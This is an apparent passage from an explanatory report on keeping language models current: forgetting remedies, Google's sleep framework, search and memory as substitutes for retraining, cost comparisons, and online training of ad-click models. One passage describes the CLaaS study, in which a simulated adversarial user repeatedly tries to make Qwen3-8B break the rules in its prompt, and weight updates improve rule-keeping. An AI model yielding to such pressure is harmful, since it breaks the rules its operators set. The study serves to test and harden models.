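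| Seven models trained from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Updating on new data alone gave the best predictions of the current crawl but some of the worst predictions of older ones. When old data was mixed in and the update steps were made smaller, the model matched the retrained series on older crawls and beat it on current and future ones, using 62% less compute.

The 113 updates on new data alone did not obviously damage the model's plasticity, or capacity to learn, since it predicted the current crawl slightly better than the reference model did. But the reference model was trained on only half as many tokens, and an average could hide a decline late in the run.

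### What each remedy costs

**Replay** means mixing old data into each update, so that the training error includes old tasks again. In the two-weight example, training then finds the solution that gets both answers right. Replay worked better than any other remedy in Apple's test, but when half of every update is old text, the developer needs twice as many tokens to cover the same amount of new text. Replay also requires keeping the old data, which is awkward if permission to use some of it expires. Li and colleagues left storage out of their costs because they assumed training would make up most of the total.

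Too much replay crowds out new material. When each update drew equally on every crawl so far, the newest crawl made up only 1/114 of the last update, or about 26 million of its 2.9 billion tokens. The model forgot almost nothing but predicted current pages worse than the retrained series did.

**Limiting changes to important weights** does not require old data during the update. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which, according to IBM, DeepMind introduced in 2017. EWC minimises

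loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. A weight that hardly affects the old task can move freely, while an important one meets resistance.

Treating each weight separately makes the calculation feasible but loses information about how the weights work together. In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally to the old task. If the penalty counts as much as the error on the new example, the first weight stops at 2 and the second stays at 1. The model then predicts 2 instead of 3 on the new example and 3 instead of 2 on the old one. EWC misses the solution that fits both examples because it doesn't track that raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the old answer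 unchanged.

EWC also needs extra running time and enough memory to store a copy of the old weights and an importance score for each one. In Apple's test, it cut the loss on older crawls by about a third but made the model worse at current ones. A related method, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. Its results were almost exactly the same as with no remedy.

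**Low-rank adapters** (LoRA) leave the original weights unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But while the adapter is attached, its changes to the model's computation also apply to questions about old material. If a developer trains the same adapter on one task after another, later tasks can overwrite earlier ones. Tests of the current task can miss this, so the developer also has to test the model on a fixed set of older material.

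Adapters save a lot of memory, because standard training methods store two extra numbers for every weight they adjust, and an adapter has relatively few weights. A training step has three parts that take roughly equal amounts of compute: running the model, passing the error back through its layers and calculating the gradient of each weight. An adapter avoids most of the third part, so it saves at most about a third of the compute, a smaller saving than for memory. Its small size also limits how much it can learn. A developer could train a separate adapter for each task, but would then need a way to choose the right one for each request.

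**Adding new parameters** avoids overwriting by freezing the old weights and storing new knowledge in new ones. The model grows with each update, so it needs more memory to run. It also needs a router, a component that decides which parts of the network handle each input. If the router sends an old question to the new weights, the model may fail at a task that its frozen weights could still do.

**Changing the learning rate**, the size of each training step, needs no extra compute or memory. Developers usually lower it towards zero by the end of pretraining so that the weights settle. To train further, they have to raise it again, and the larger steps can undo some of what the model has learned. Li and colleagues got the best results by raising the rate to a peak one-thirtieth of the original. Higher peaks made everything worse, and lower ones preserved old knowledge but slowed new learning.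 Lowering the peak with each update ("ever smaller steps" in the table) had a similar trade-off.

Earlier work gave different advice. Li and colleagues report that Gupta and colleagues (2023) and Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) recommended raising the rate to about its original peak. Those two studies and a 2024 study by Parmar and colleagues continued pretraining on web text for two to seven rounds, without focusing on how the web changes over time. Li and colleagues think the best peak was lower in their test because the updates were smaller and more frequent.

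### When retraining from scratch still wins

The 2.6-fold saving depends on how often the developer wants a new model. The last of the seven retrained models used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updating run. A developer that needed only one model, in July 2024, would have done better to train it from scratch. Li and colleagues also tried updating with a total budget of 220 billion tokens, and the updated models remained somewhat worse than models trained from scratch on the same number of tokens. Updating saves much more for a developer that wants a new model after every crawl, because training all 114 models from scratch at the same token budgets would take about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the updating run.

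The best mix of old and new data also depends on the subject. Replay made the models worse at predicting documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because much of the old web text predated it. Replay helped with NumPy, a much older library. Models trained without replay improved on NumPy until about 2016 and then gradually got worse at it, but models trained with replay still did worse than the retrained series. On question-and-answer sites, replay helped with mathematics but hurt on Stack Overflow, where the programming content changes quickly. A general-purpose chatbot has to handle all of these subjects, so any single mixture will suit some of them badly.

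The results were more encouraging for facts in Wikipedia, where models trained without replay remained competitive even on facts that had not changed. Their scores for a given month often peaked years after they had trained on that month's crawl, probably because later pages repeated the same facts and so provided some replay.

Retraining from scratch kept a small lead over updating on 22 standard tests of general ability. The model trained from scratch on all 114 crawls scored 50.6, compared with 50.1 for the best updated model and 49.3 for the updated model that did best on older crawls. Those gaps are large relative to the range of scores, since the model trained only on the 2013 crawl already scored 48.5. In another experiment, a model that started from the 2013 model and trained on the other 113 crawls all at once scored 49.9, so some of the gap may come from where training started rather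 than from the order of the data.

### Google's memory with several speeds

Google Research has tried to reduce forgetting by changing the design of the network. Behrouz and Mirrokni's post *Introducing Nested Learning* (November 2025) compares the transformer, the standard design for language models, to a person with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the present but can't form new long-term memories. The network's attention layers handle the text in the current input, and that information is lost when the conversation ends. The feedforward layers hold what the model learned in pretraining and don't change afterwards.

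Google's "continuum memory system" adds memory between these extremes. It is a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Each block adds up the changes computed from its data and applies them together at the end of its interval, so slower blocks keep their old contents for longer while faster ones adapt. The full paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), extends the idea to training itself and describes a model and its training algorithm as one system of nested learning problems.

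Google built a test model called Hope on these principles. According to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*, the tests used models with 340 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on 100 billion tokens. Hope's perplexity was about 13, compared with about 20 for a transformer and 14 for Titans, an earlier Google design. These are good results for a small language model, but perplexity tests do not measure whether a model keeps its old abilities after many updates. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's news site that the results do not resolve the problem of forgetting.

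In Google's next paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) largely agree. They write that updating blocks at different speeds only postpones forgetting, because new knowledge still competes with old knowledge for the same weights.

### How the sleep framework works

The June 2026 paper adds a second phase, called sleep, in which the model stops taking input and reorganises what it has learned. During the wake phase, the model handles new text as usual and its faster memory blocks store information from it. Sleep begins when a fast block is due for an update that might erase some of that information.

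The first stage of sleep is consolidation. The software calculates new weights for the fast block but does not apply them yet. It then sets up a "teacher", which is the current model with its recent knowledge intact, and a "student", which has the new weights plus a small set of unused parameters in the next, slower block. Training adjusts only those extra parameters until the student behaves like the teacher. The software then applies the new weights, switches on the extra parameters and clears temporary ones that earlier sleeps left in the fast block.

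Behrouz and colleagues call this transfer "knowledge seeding". The student writes text, and the teacher's probabilities for each token show where the two differ. Then, in a round of reinforcement learning, the student is given the beginning of a text the teacher wrote and continues it. Its reward is higher the closer its continuation is to the teacher's in meaning and wording. The older weights stay frozen, so the transfer can't overwrite them. To keep the model from growing without limit, the extra parameters can exist from the start and stay switched off until the model needs them, but the developer would then have to decide in advance how much spare capacity to include.

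The second stage, dreaming, builds on SEAL, a 2025 system in which a model writes its own training data. The model generates several texts about what it has recently learned, while its router brings in randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the texts whose gradients suggest they would be most useful, along with a few random ones. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each text it keeps, and rewards the model for writing that text if the copy then does better on a test. The method needs this test to decide which texts were useful, although the abstract describes it as self-improvement "without human supervision".

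### What Google tested

In Google's most direct test of forgetting, models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English, one after the other. They had seen neither language in pretraining. A model that learned only from material in its prompt lost most of what it had gained, and ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting in at least one language. With three consolidation stages, Hope did almost as well after learning both languages as when it learned each separately. It also did better than EWC when Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters had to learn new categories of text one after another.

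Another test measured how well models could answer questions about passages they had studied, without seeing the passages again.

| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming. Consolidation alone did only a few points better than fine-tuning, and the full method beat SEAL by two to three points. The model seems to have learned much more from writing about a passage in several ways than from training on the passage itself.

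Other results are harder to connect to forgetting. The method raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 73.8% to 79.2%. The score still reached 78.2% without the extra parameters, so they added only one point. However, their main purpose is to protect old knowledge, which this test did not measure. On visual puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, but the test set had only eight puzzles and excluded tasks that remained unsolvable under standard settings.

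The research drew wider attention after Google published a post about it, *The sleep framework*, on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, pointed out that the post gives no figure for how much compute a sleep cycle takes and mentions no plan to use the method in a product. The publication also found no replication by outsiders. The compute figure matters because dreaming requires fine-tuning and testing many copies of the model. If a cycle takes about as much compute as a training run, developers will have little reason to run it often, however well it prevents forgetting.

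A separate paper by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, also called *Language Models Need Sleep*, uses an offline phase for a different purpose. The model moves recent context into fast-changing weights so that it can handle long tasks without keeping all the text in its working memory.

### How much cheaper an update could be

Apple's test gives a rough idea of the possible saving. An update on one crawl used 2.9 billion tokens, about 1/75 of the 220 billion needed for the last model trained from scratch. If the same ratio held for the hypothetical $500 million retraining in the previous section, updating the base model would cost less than $7 million. The developer would usually also have to repeat the $20 million post-training, bringing the total to about $27 million. That is about one-twentieth of the cost of retraining and post-training a new model, so the square-root rule would justify updating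 more than four times as often. Post-training would account for three-quarters of the $27 million, so making base-model updates even cheaper would save little.

It is uncertain whether that ratio would hold for the largest models. Apple's biggest model was less than a tenth the size of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter version, and Google's language models had at most 8 billion parameters. In Apple's test, the 3-billion-parameter models forgot slightly less than the 1-billion-parameter ones. With new data alone and 220 billion tokens, the average loss on older crawls was 0.072 for the larger model and 0.079 for the smaller. This is somewhat encouraging, but the two sizes are too close together to show much about models many times larger.

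A finished chatbot could also lose abilities it gained in post-training, such as following instructions, using tools and refusing dangerous requests. Apple tested only base models, so its results do not show whether these abilities would survive dozens of updates and repeated post-training. Google's experiments included post-trained models, but its translation test covered only two languages in sequence, far short of years of regular updates.

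Even if forgetting were solved, developers would still sometimes start a new model. In Apple's simulation of eleven years of updates, every update kept the original model's size, design and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). A developer that wants a larger or better-designed model can reuse its data and perhaps some of its weights, but it will usually need another long pretraining run.

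## Search tools and memory as substitutes for retraining

Forgetting matters less if a developer seldom has to teach its model anything new. General abilities such as reading, reasoning and writing code remain useful even when facts change, such as who runs a company. Supporters of search therefore argue that a developer can leave the weights unchanged and use a search engine to supply information about events since training.

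Search can also be more current than any training schedule. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's flagship model has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so it needs search to answer questions about later events. Post-training and testing take time, so even a model retrained every month would lack the latest news.

In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved passages to the model's input. OpenAI trained WebGPT (2021) with human feedback to use a web browser. Meta's Toolformer (2023) learned when to call tools such as a search engine or a calculator by inserting trial calls into ordinary text and keeping those that made the next words easier to predict. Current assistants combine these ideas. They write a query, read the results, open some pages and often search again before answering.

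### One question, from search to answer

In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), Walters, Chen and Toni give an example of this process going wrong. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and replied that Chriss was still chief executive, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website.

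The model first has to decide to search. Luna did, but Walters and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sahil Kale in which four models used their built-in search on only 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it. A model can miss the need to search even more easily when the user hasn't asked a question. If a user wants a letter addressed to PayPal's chief executive, a model that remembers Chriss in that job has no particular reason to check the name.

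A search can also fail because the query is poorly chosen. Luna restricted its search to PayPal's website and included Chriss's name, which probably favoured older pages about him. A search for the company's chief executive without a name would have been more likely to find Lores.

Even a good query returns a mix of old and new text, because pages stay online after the facts change and a page from last year can rank above one from last week. Some results are also wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that human checkers found 89.5% of the web search results they reviewed to be factually accurate.

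The model then has to read what it found. A search engine returns snippets, short extracts from each page, and Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of its searches. Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six open-weight model set-ups the same saved search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. This comparison could mislead, because the questions on which models open no page may differ from the others. But in a separate test, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put that page in its prompt.

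Finally, the model has to use the evidence. With the right page in its prompt, the smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims, down from 16. To see why, Walters and colleagues gave models a prompt that named a footballer's old club, followed by a page naming the new one, and estimated which club the model favoured at each layer of the network. When Qwen3-8B failed, the page had still influenced it, because the model favoured the new club in some of the upper layers before switching to the old one in the last few.

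Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, looked for the step where stronger models most often fail. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether its searches had found the necessary evidence. They then ran the model again on that evidence alone, and once more with the other search results added. The most common problem was distraction, where the model could answer from the right documents but went wrong when it also saw conflicting ones.

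A second experiment by Hu and colleagues varied the distracting documents. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when given only the right evidence. Its score fell to 64.6% with outdated documents added, and to 55.6% with a mix of outdated and off-topic ones. When the mix also included fabricated pages and old pages with new dates, and the researchers hid the web addresses, it scored 34.0%. Dates and addresses strongly influenced which documents models relied on. Swapping the addresses of true and false pages, without changing their text, cut accuracy by 23.6 points.

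### How much search helps with fresh facts

Despite these failures, search helps a great deal. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions, most of which needed several searches, about news from November and December 2025. The table compares its results with those of Hu and colleagues, who used 144 questions from three existing tests.

| Test | Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
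|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNewsBench | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| LiveNewsBench | GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| LiveNewsBench | Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

The gains differ partly because the two studies used different kinds of questions. Zhang and colleagues excluded questions whose answers might change, so few outdated answers on the web could mislead the model. Hu and colleagues chose questions about facts that do change, and nearly half came from a test whose creators had revised each question until leading models kept failing it. Everyday questions about recent events probably fall between these two sets.

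The results of Walters and colleagues support that guess. They tested models on 225 facts that had changed since training, including football transfers, drug labels and company accounts. Without search, Luna got 23.3% of the open questions right. With its normal web search, it got 93.5% right, excluding questions it declined to answer. A developer whose customers mostly ask for facts of this kind has little reason to train each one into the model's weights.

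### What search replaces badly

A search engine works best when somebody has written the answer down, as with a share price, a new law or the manual for a software library. Skill is harder to look up. An experienced claims handler can often tell that an invoice looks wrong without being able to list the signs, so no page or memory file contains what they know. *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, makes this point about tacit judgement and counts more than 20 start-ups built around systems that learn from use. These companies are betting that businesses will pay to capture such knowledge, but their number is weak evidence of how well the products work.

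Despite this limit, retrieval probably covers most questions about documents. The researcher Jack Morris, who argues for storing knowledge in weights, says retrieval fails when an answer depends on connecting several documents that only imply it. But even he found it hard to write test questions that retrieval could not handle, as he admits in *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is* (2025).

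A model also has to notice that something has changed, which gets harder as it ages. It searches when its knowledge seems insufficient, but an outdated belief seems as reliable to it as a current one. In its first months, a model holds few outdated beliefs, and it can catch many of them by searching for anything described as "latest". After three years it would hold far more, many of them about things that change so rarely that it would not think to check. Developers can reduce the problem by stating the date in the prompt, as Walters and colleagues did, or by listing major changes there, as Anthropic once did for the Trump presidency. Such a list has to stay short, and someone has to know which changes to include.

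### Long prompts and memory files

Besides using search, a developer can supply new information without training by putting whole documents into the context window, the text a model can take in at once. GPT-6 Astra's context window holds about a million tokens. A company can also keep its documents in a database and fetch the relevant ones.

Long prompts slow models down. A transformer compares every token with every token, itself included, so 4 tokens require 16 comparisons and 12 require 144. According to Morris, output falls from about 10,000 tokens per second with 1,000 tokens of context to 130 with 128,000. He also cites tests by the database company Chroma in which models performed worse as irrelevant text was added. Hu and colleagues, however, found that adding more outdated documents or moving the correct one made no significant difference to GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy, which depended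 much more on the content of the extra documents than on their number.

Database searches can return the wrong document when several are similar. Databases usually store each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the query. Morris found that the embeddings of documents about Visa and Mastercard were so close that a search about one returned the other. His team reduced the overlap by giving the embedding model neighbouring documents as context, so engineers can reduce the problem without retraining the language model.

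Memory files can hold facts and also some of what a model learns on the job about how to do a task. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a "playbook", a text file of procedures drawn from its earlier attempts at tasks in a copy of Gmail. Its success rate on three-step tasks rose from 32.4% to 46.5%, but the gain nearly disappeared on ten-step tasks.

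### Prompts against weight updates

The same study compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B. Some changed only its prompt, and others changed its weights. In one test, the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing facts that had stayed the same. The model learned the most new facts with GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, scoring up to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Training the model to imitate correct answers while staying close to its earlier version reduced its score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning improved the score on changed facts by 1.6 points on average without a matching loss elsewhere.

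All eight methods did poorly, and none used a search engine. With search, the same base model answered 85.8% of open questions correctly in the tests by Walters and colleagues. The questions and scoring were different, so the two numbers can't be compared closely, but the gap is large enough to suggest that looking up a changed fact works much better than either kind of update.

Weight updates did better when the model learned one kind of task after another. GEPA raised performance on financial questions by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Of the eight methods, only one finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks, and it trained the weights using the previous version of the model as a teacher. The test was somewhat unfair to prompt-based methods because it made each one carry a single prompt from task to task. A company could instead save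 the finance prompt and load it for financial questions.

*CLaaS*, published in June by Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), reports the strongest result in favour of updating weights, using a system for "continual learning as a service". In the test, Qwen3-8B had a set of complicated rules in its prompt, and a second model played a user who tried over several turns to make it break them. The attacker adapted as its target improved. The test used 100 scenarios, in five batches of 20. After each conversation, a program judged whether the model had kept the rules, and the system used the stored conversations to train a small adapter, which it loaded into the running model. For comparison, another copy learned only from examples of earlier scenarios in its prompt.

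| Method | Rules kept in scenarios not yet seen | Rules kept in all scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| PPO, a standard RL method | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation, the best weight update | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The 61.2% matters most because the final score includes scenarios the model had trained on. Fallah and colleagues also found that the best weight update caused about half as much forgetting as the prompt method, 4.2 points compared with 8.9. Each figure is an average over nine runs, so a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to luck.

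Adding more text to the prompt was unlikely to help much, because the rules were already there and the model broke them anyway. It had to get better at following them under pressure, which is a skill. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weights can hold skills that a prompt does not convey to a small model. It provides no evidence about fresh facts, and a larger model might have learned more from the examples.

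### What a search costs

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists web search at $10 per 1,000 searches, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same price for its reasoning models. At that rate, $1 million buys 100 million searches, and the $500 million for the hypothetical retraining in earlier sections would buy 50 billion.

The search fee is often the smaller part of the bill, because both companies also charge for the text that a search brings in. Anthropic puts an average web page at 2,500 tokens and charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so opening one page costs as much as the fee for one search. Search results add to the bill too. OpenAI charges a fixed 8,000 tokens for each search by two of its smaller models, and the next table uses the same amount for Opus. For the harder question, the table uses DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's averages on LiveNewsBench, which are 3.3 searches and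 2.6 pages.

| Cost on Claude Opus 5.5 | One search, one page | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $0.010 | $0.033 |
| Text of search results | $0.032 | $0.106 |
| Text of opened pages | $0.010 | $0.026 |
| Total | $0.052 | $0.165 |

On this estimate, $1 million pays for about 19 million simple look-ups or 6 million harder ones. The true numbers would be somewhat lower, because the table leaves out the cost of writing the answer and of rereading the results in later turns. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest Claude model, costs $0.10 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. A simple look-up with Haiku 5.5 costs about 1.1 cents, nearly all of it the search fee.

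A busy service could spend more on search than on an update. Ten million simple look-ups a day on Opus would cost about $15.6 million a month, so in two months they would cost more than the $27 million estimated earlier for updating a base model and repeating its post-training. But the service would still need search after the update, because people would ask about prices, local businesses and last night's news. If the update made a fifth of the look-ups unnecessary, it would save $3.1 million a month and take almost nine months to pay for itself.

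These are the prices customers pay, and the companies' own costs are presumably lower. When a business uses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, the business pays for each search and Anthropic pays for training, which gives Anthropic a reason to prefer search even where training would be cheaper overall. In its own consumer apps, Anthropic pays for both.

### Rereading a document or training it in

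The price comparison changes when a model needs the same material every time. Gradient Flow points out that a company that feeds its documents to a model at the start of every session pays to process them each time. Suppose a company handbook is 125,000 tokens long, which is Anthropic's example figure for a long research paper. Reading it once with Opus 5.5 costs $0.50, so 1,000 requests a day would cost $500.

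Anthropic's prompt caching reduces this cost by storing the processed text and charging Opus users 5% of the normal price to reuse it. If the company using the handbook renewed the stored copy every hour, at $1 a time, its daily cost would fall to about $48. Using the handbook still wouldn't be free, because the model has to compare each new word with the stored text.

Training can be even cheaper than repeatedly reading the handbook from cache. OpenAI's list price for fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an older model, is $25 per million tokens, so one pass through the handbook would cost about $3. A single pass would teach the model little, but even the equivalent of a hundred passes, including rewritten versions and practice questions, would cost about $313, less than a week of cached reading. A company might save more by training a small model to replace a large one on a narrow task, since Haiku's input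 price is one-fortieth of Opus's.

Training a model on documents doesn't ensure that it recalls them accurately. In Google's sleep experiments, the best training method answered fewer than half of the questions about passages the model had studied but could no longer see. An employee asking about parental leave needs the actual rule, and a model that reads the handbook can quote it. The company can also limit a stored document to certain employees, which is hard once the text is in the weights. Training suits material that many requests need and that rarely changes, especially when the aim is to teach a way of working.

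OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing users can continue only "for the coming months". Its customers will then have to rely on prompts, search and whatever OpenAI trains into its models, or switch to another supplier.

### How search changes the retraining interval

Under the square-root rule from the section on costs, a search tool that removes three-quarters of the staleness cost doubles the best interval between updates. The table covers other shares of that cost, using the earlier example in which each month of a model's age adds $10 million to the monthly loss.

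| Share of staleness cost removed by search | Interval for a $500 million update | Interval for a $20 million update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 2 months |
| 42% | 13 months | 2.6 months |
| 75% | 20 months | 4 months |
| 83% | 24 months | 4.8 months |
| 99% | 100 months | 20 months |

In the tests above, search removed 42% of GPT-5.4's errors on the questions that Hu and colleagues used, and 83% of DeepSeek's on LiveNewsBench. A newly trained model would also get some of those questions wrong, so the share of errors that search removes is only a rough guide to the share of the staleness cost it removes.

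Both figures cover only facts. If outdated facts account for half of what an old model loses and weaker skills for the other half, a search tool that fixes 83% of the factual half removes about 41% of the total. The interval between expensive updates then grows from 10 months to 13. Search would end retraining only if it removed almost all of the loss, including the loss from customers leaving for a more capable rival.

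Search can still be worth a lot of money without changing the schedule much. In the 75% case, the combined cost of updates and staleness falls from an average of $100 million a month to $50 million. At 5.2 cents each, the $50 million saved would pay for about 960 million simple look-ups a month.

### Whether search makes training more valuable

Models differ widely in how well they use search tools. On LiveNewsBench, with identical tools and limits, accuracy ranged from 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking. Some of the failures were formatting errors. Kimi K2 Thinking used the wrong format for its searches or page visits on 44% of the questions, while the best models did so on 0.5%. Training can correct such errors, and Zhang and colleagues published more than 600 practice questions for that purpose.

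Stronger models also tend to gain more from search. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, search added 30.6 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and 4.2 to Qwen3-8B's. Training a better model therefore tends to make search more useful too. If each month of a model's age in the 75% example also cost $2 million in lost improvements to search, the best interval for the $500 million update would be about 15 months instead of 20.

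However, search skills don't go out of date as quickly as facts do. A model that has learned to open pages and compare dates can do the same with next year's news without further training. The gain from teaching these skills is large, but most of it comes once, so it justifies a single heavier round of post-training more than regular rounds. The gain would recur if the tools kept changing or if rivals kept finding better ways to train models to use them.

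Developers may also get part of the gain by changing the software around the model. Hu and colleagues added a step in which the model judges and filters the documents before answering. On the set with fabricated pages and visible addresses, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% but cut GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8% to 19.8%, so the step helps only if the model can already judge documents well.

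A model's own search tool is often the best one for it. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) compared search providers on 500 questions about current facts, and the built-in search was the most accurate for all five models. This may be because the model and its search tool were trained together, or because the built-in search had a better index. But on LiveNewsBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% with the researchers' simple search software and 40.0% with Anthropic's search service, although the two set-ups had different limits on searching. Replacing Anthropic's service with the simpler software might have improved the model's answers far more than another round of training.

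## Training on what users do

Search tools can find facts that somebody has written down, but not which advert a particular person will click on next. Companies that need to predict clicks have continuously trained models on users' recent behaviour for more than a decade. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has applied the idea to language models. Advertising systems retrain because people's interests change by the hour, while Cursor's frequent retraining has more to do with how reinforcement learning works.

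### How a click becomes training data

Google auctions the adverts in its search results and charges advertisers when somebody clicks, so to run the auction it has to estimate how likely a click is. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described a system that made these estimates billions of times a day and learned from the outcomes as they arrived. Its model, a logistic regression, has a weight for each feature of a search, such as a word in the query. It adds up the weights of the features present and converts the total into a probability, p. The system then records y, which is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not, and changes those weights in proportion to y − p. If the model predicted 5%, the weights rise by a step proportional to 0.95 after a click and fall by a step proportional to 0.05 if there is no click. The system trains on each example only once, so it can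 keep learning without rereading old data.

Users may click on an advert some time after seeing it, so a company can't immediately tell which adverts they have ignored. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) explains that this delay makes it hard to build a representative set of examples in real time. If a company waits an hour before counting an advert as ignored, it trains on data at least an hour old, but if it doesn't wait, it mislabels every advert that somebody clicks on later.

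*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, handles these steps. When the system shows someone an item, it logs the features the model used under a key unique to that request. Users' actions arrive in a separate stream, and a program called a joiner matches each action to its request. A person may buy something days after first seeing it, so the system moves features that have waited a long time from memory to disk. The matched examples go straight to the training machines. Users ignore far more items than they act on, so the system trains on only a sample of the ignored items and corrects the predicted probabilities afterwards.

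The new weights must then reach the machines that serve users. ByteDance's models take up several terabytes, mostly in embedding tables, which hold a separate row of numbers for each user and each item. Only a small fraction of users and items produce new data in any one minute, so ByteDance copies just the changed rows, about once a minute. An update of 100,000 rows with 1,024 numbers each is about 400 megabytes. The layers that all users share change much more slowly, and ByteDance copies them once a day, when traffic is low.

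This structure makes continuous training much safer for a recommender than for a language model, which has no such rows for its users. Changing one user's row leaves every other user's row unchanged, so the kind of forgetting described earlier can't happen in much of the model.

### What fresh weights are worth

Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of advert clicks to measure the value of frequent updates. They trained a model on five days of data, then simulated updating it at different intervals over the next two days. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked advert above a random ignored one, which would be 50% for guessing.

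| Interval between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours gained about a quarter of a point. Updating every hour gained another 0.12 points, and updating every half hour added only 0.02 more. The effect was far larger in live use, where continuous training of one of ByteDance's advertising models raised AUC by 14% to 18% over ordinary batch training on each day of a week-long test. The paper does not give the age of the batch-trained model, so it is hard to tell how much of this gain a daily update would have produced.

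Facebook found a smaller benefit. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that training daily instead of weekly reduced prediction error by about 1%. Choosing the right features and type of model mattered much more.

Newer advertising models still lose accuracy as they age, though at different speeds. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a six-month-old checkpoint lost 3.40 points of its gain. Stored summaries of each user's history aged more slowly, so the company could recompute them when a user clicked and refresh the rest once a week. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) report in *X-split Argus* that their model's advantage shrinks by about 0.05 percentage points per day, and they fine-tune it daily. At that rate, its 0.81% improvement over the previous system would be gone in about 16 days.

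Such small differences can be worth a lot of money, which is why advertising companies work hard for fractions of a percent. When Ploshkin and colleagues tried the new model on live traffic, clicks rose by 2.96% and the value of the sales and other actions that advertisers wanted rose by 4.65%. The new model needed 15% more graphics processors to serve the same traffic. These gains came from a new design rather than fresher weights.

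Updates can go out of date before they reach the serving machines. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. In a 200-terabyte model, that would be 20 terabytes, which take over 26 minutes to send through a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Their alternative, LiveUpdate, trains small adapters on idle processors in the serving machines. Compared with a model updated every ten minutes, a model without updates scored 1.29% lower over an hour on ByteDance data, and LiveUpdate scored 0.12% higher. Yu and colleagues tested LiveUpdate on a cluster that imitated a live service, and extrapolated from earlier studies at ByteDance and Tencent to claim that it could raise revenue by 1.6% to 4.1%.

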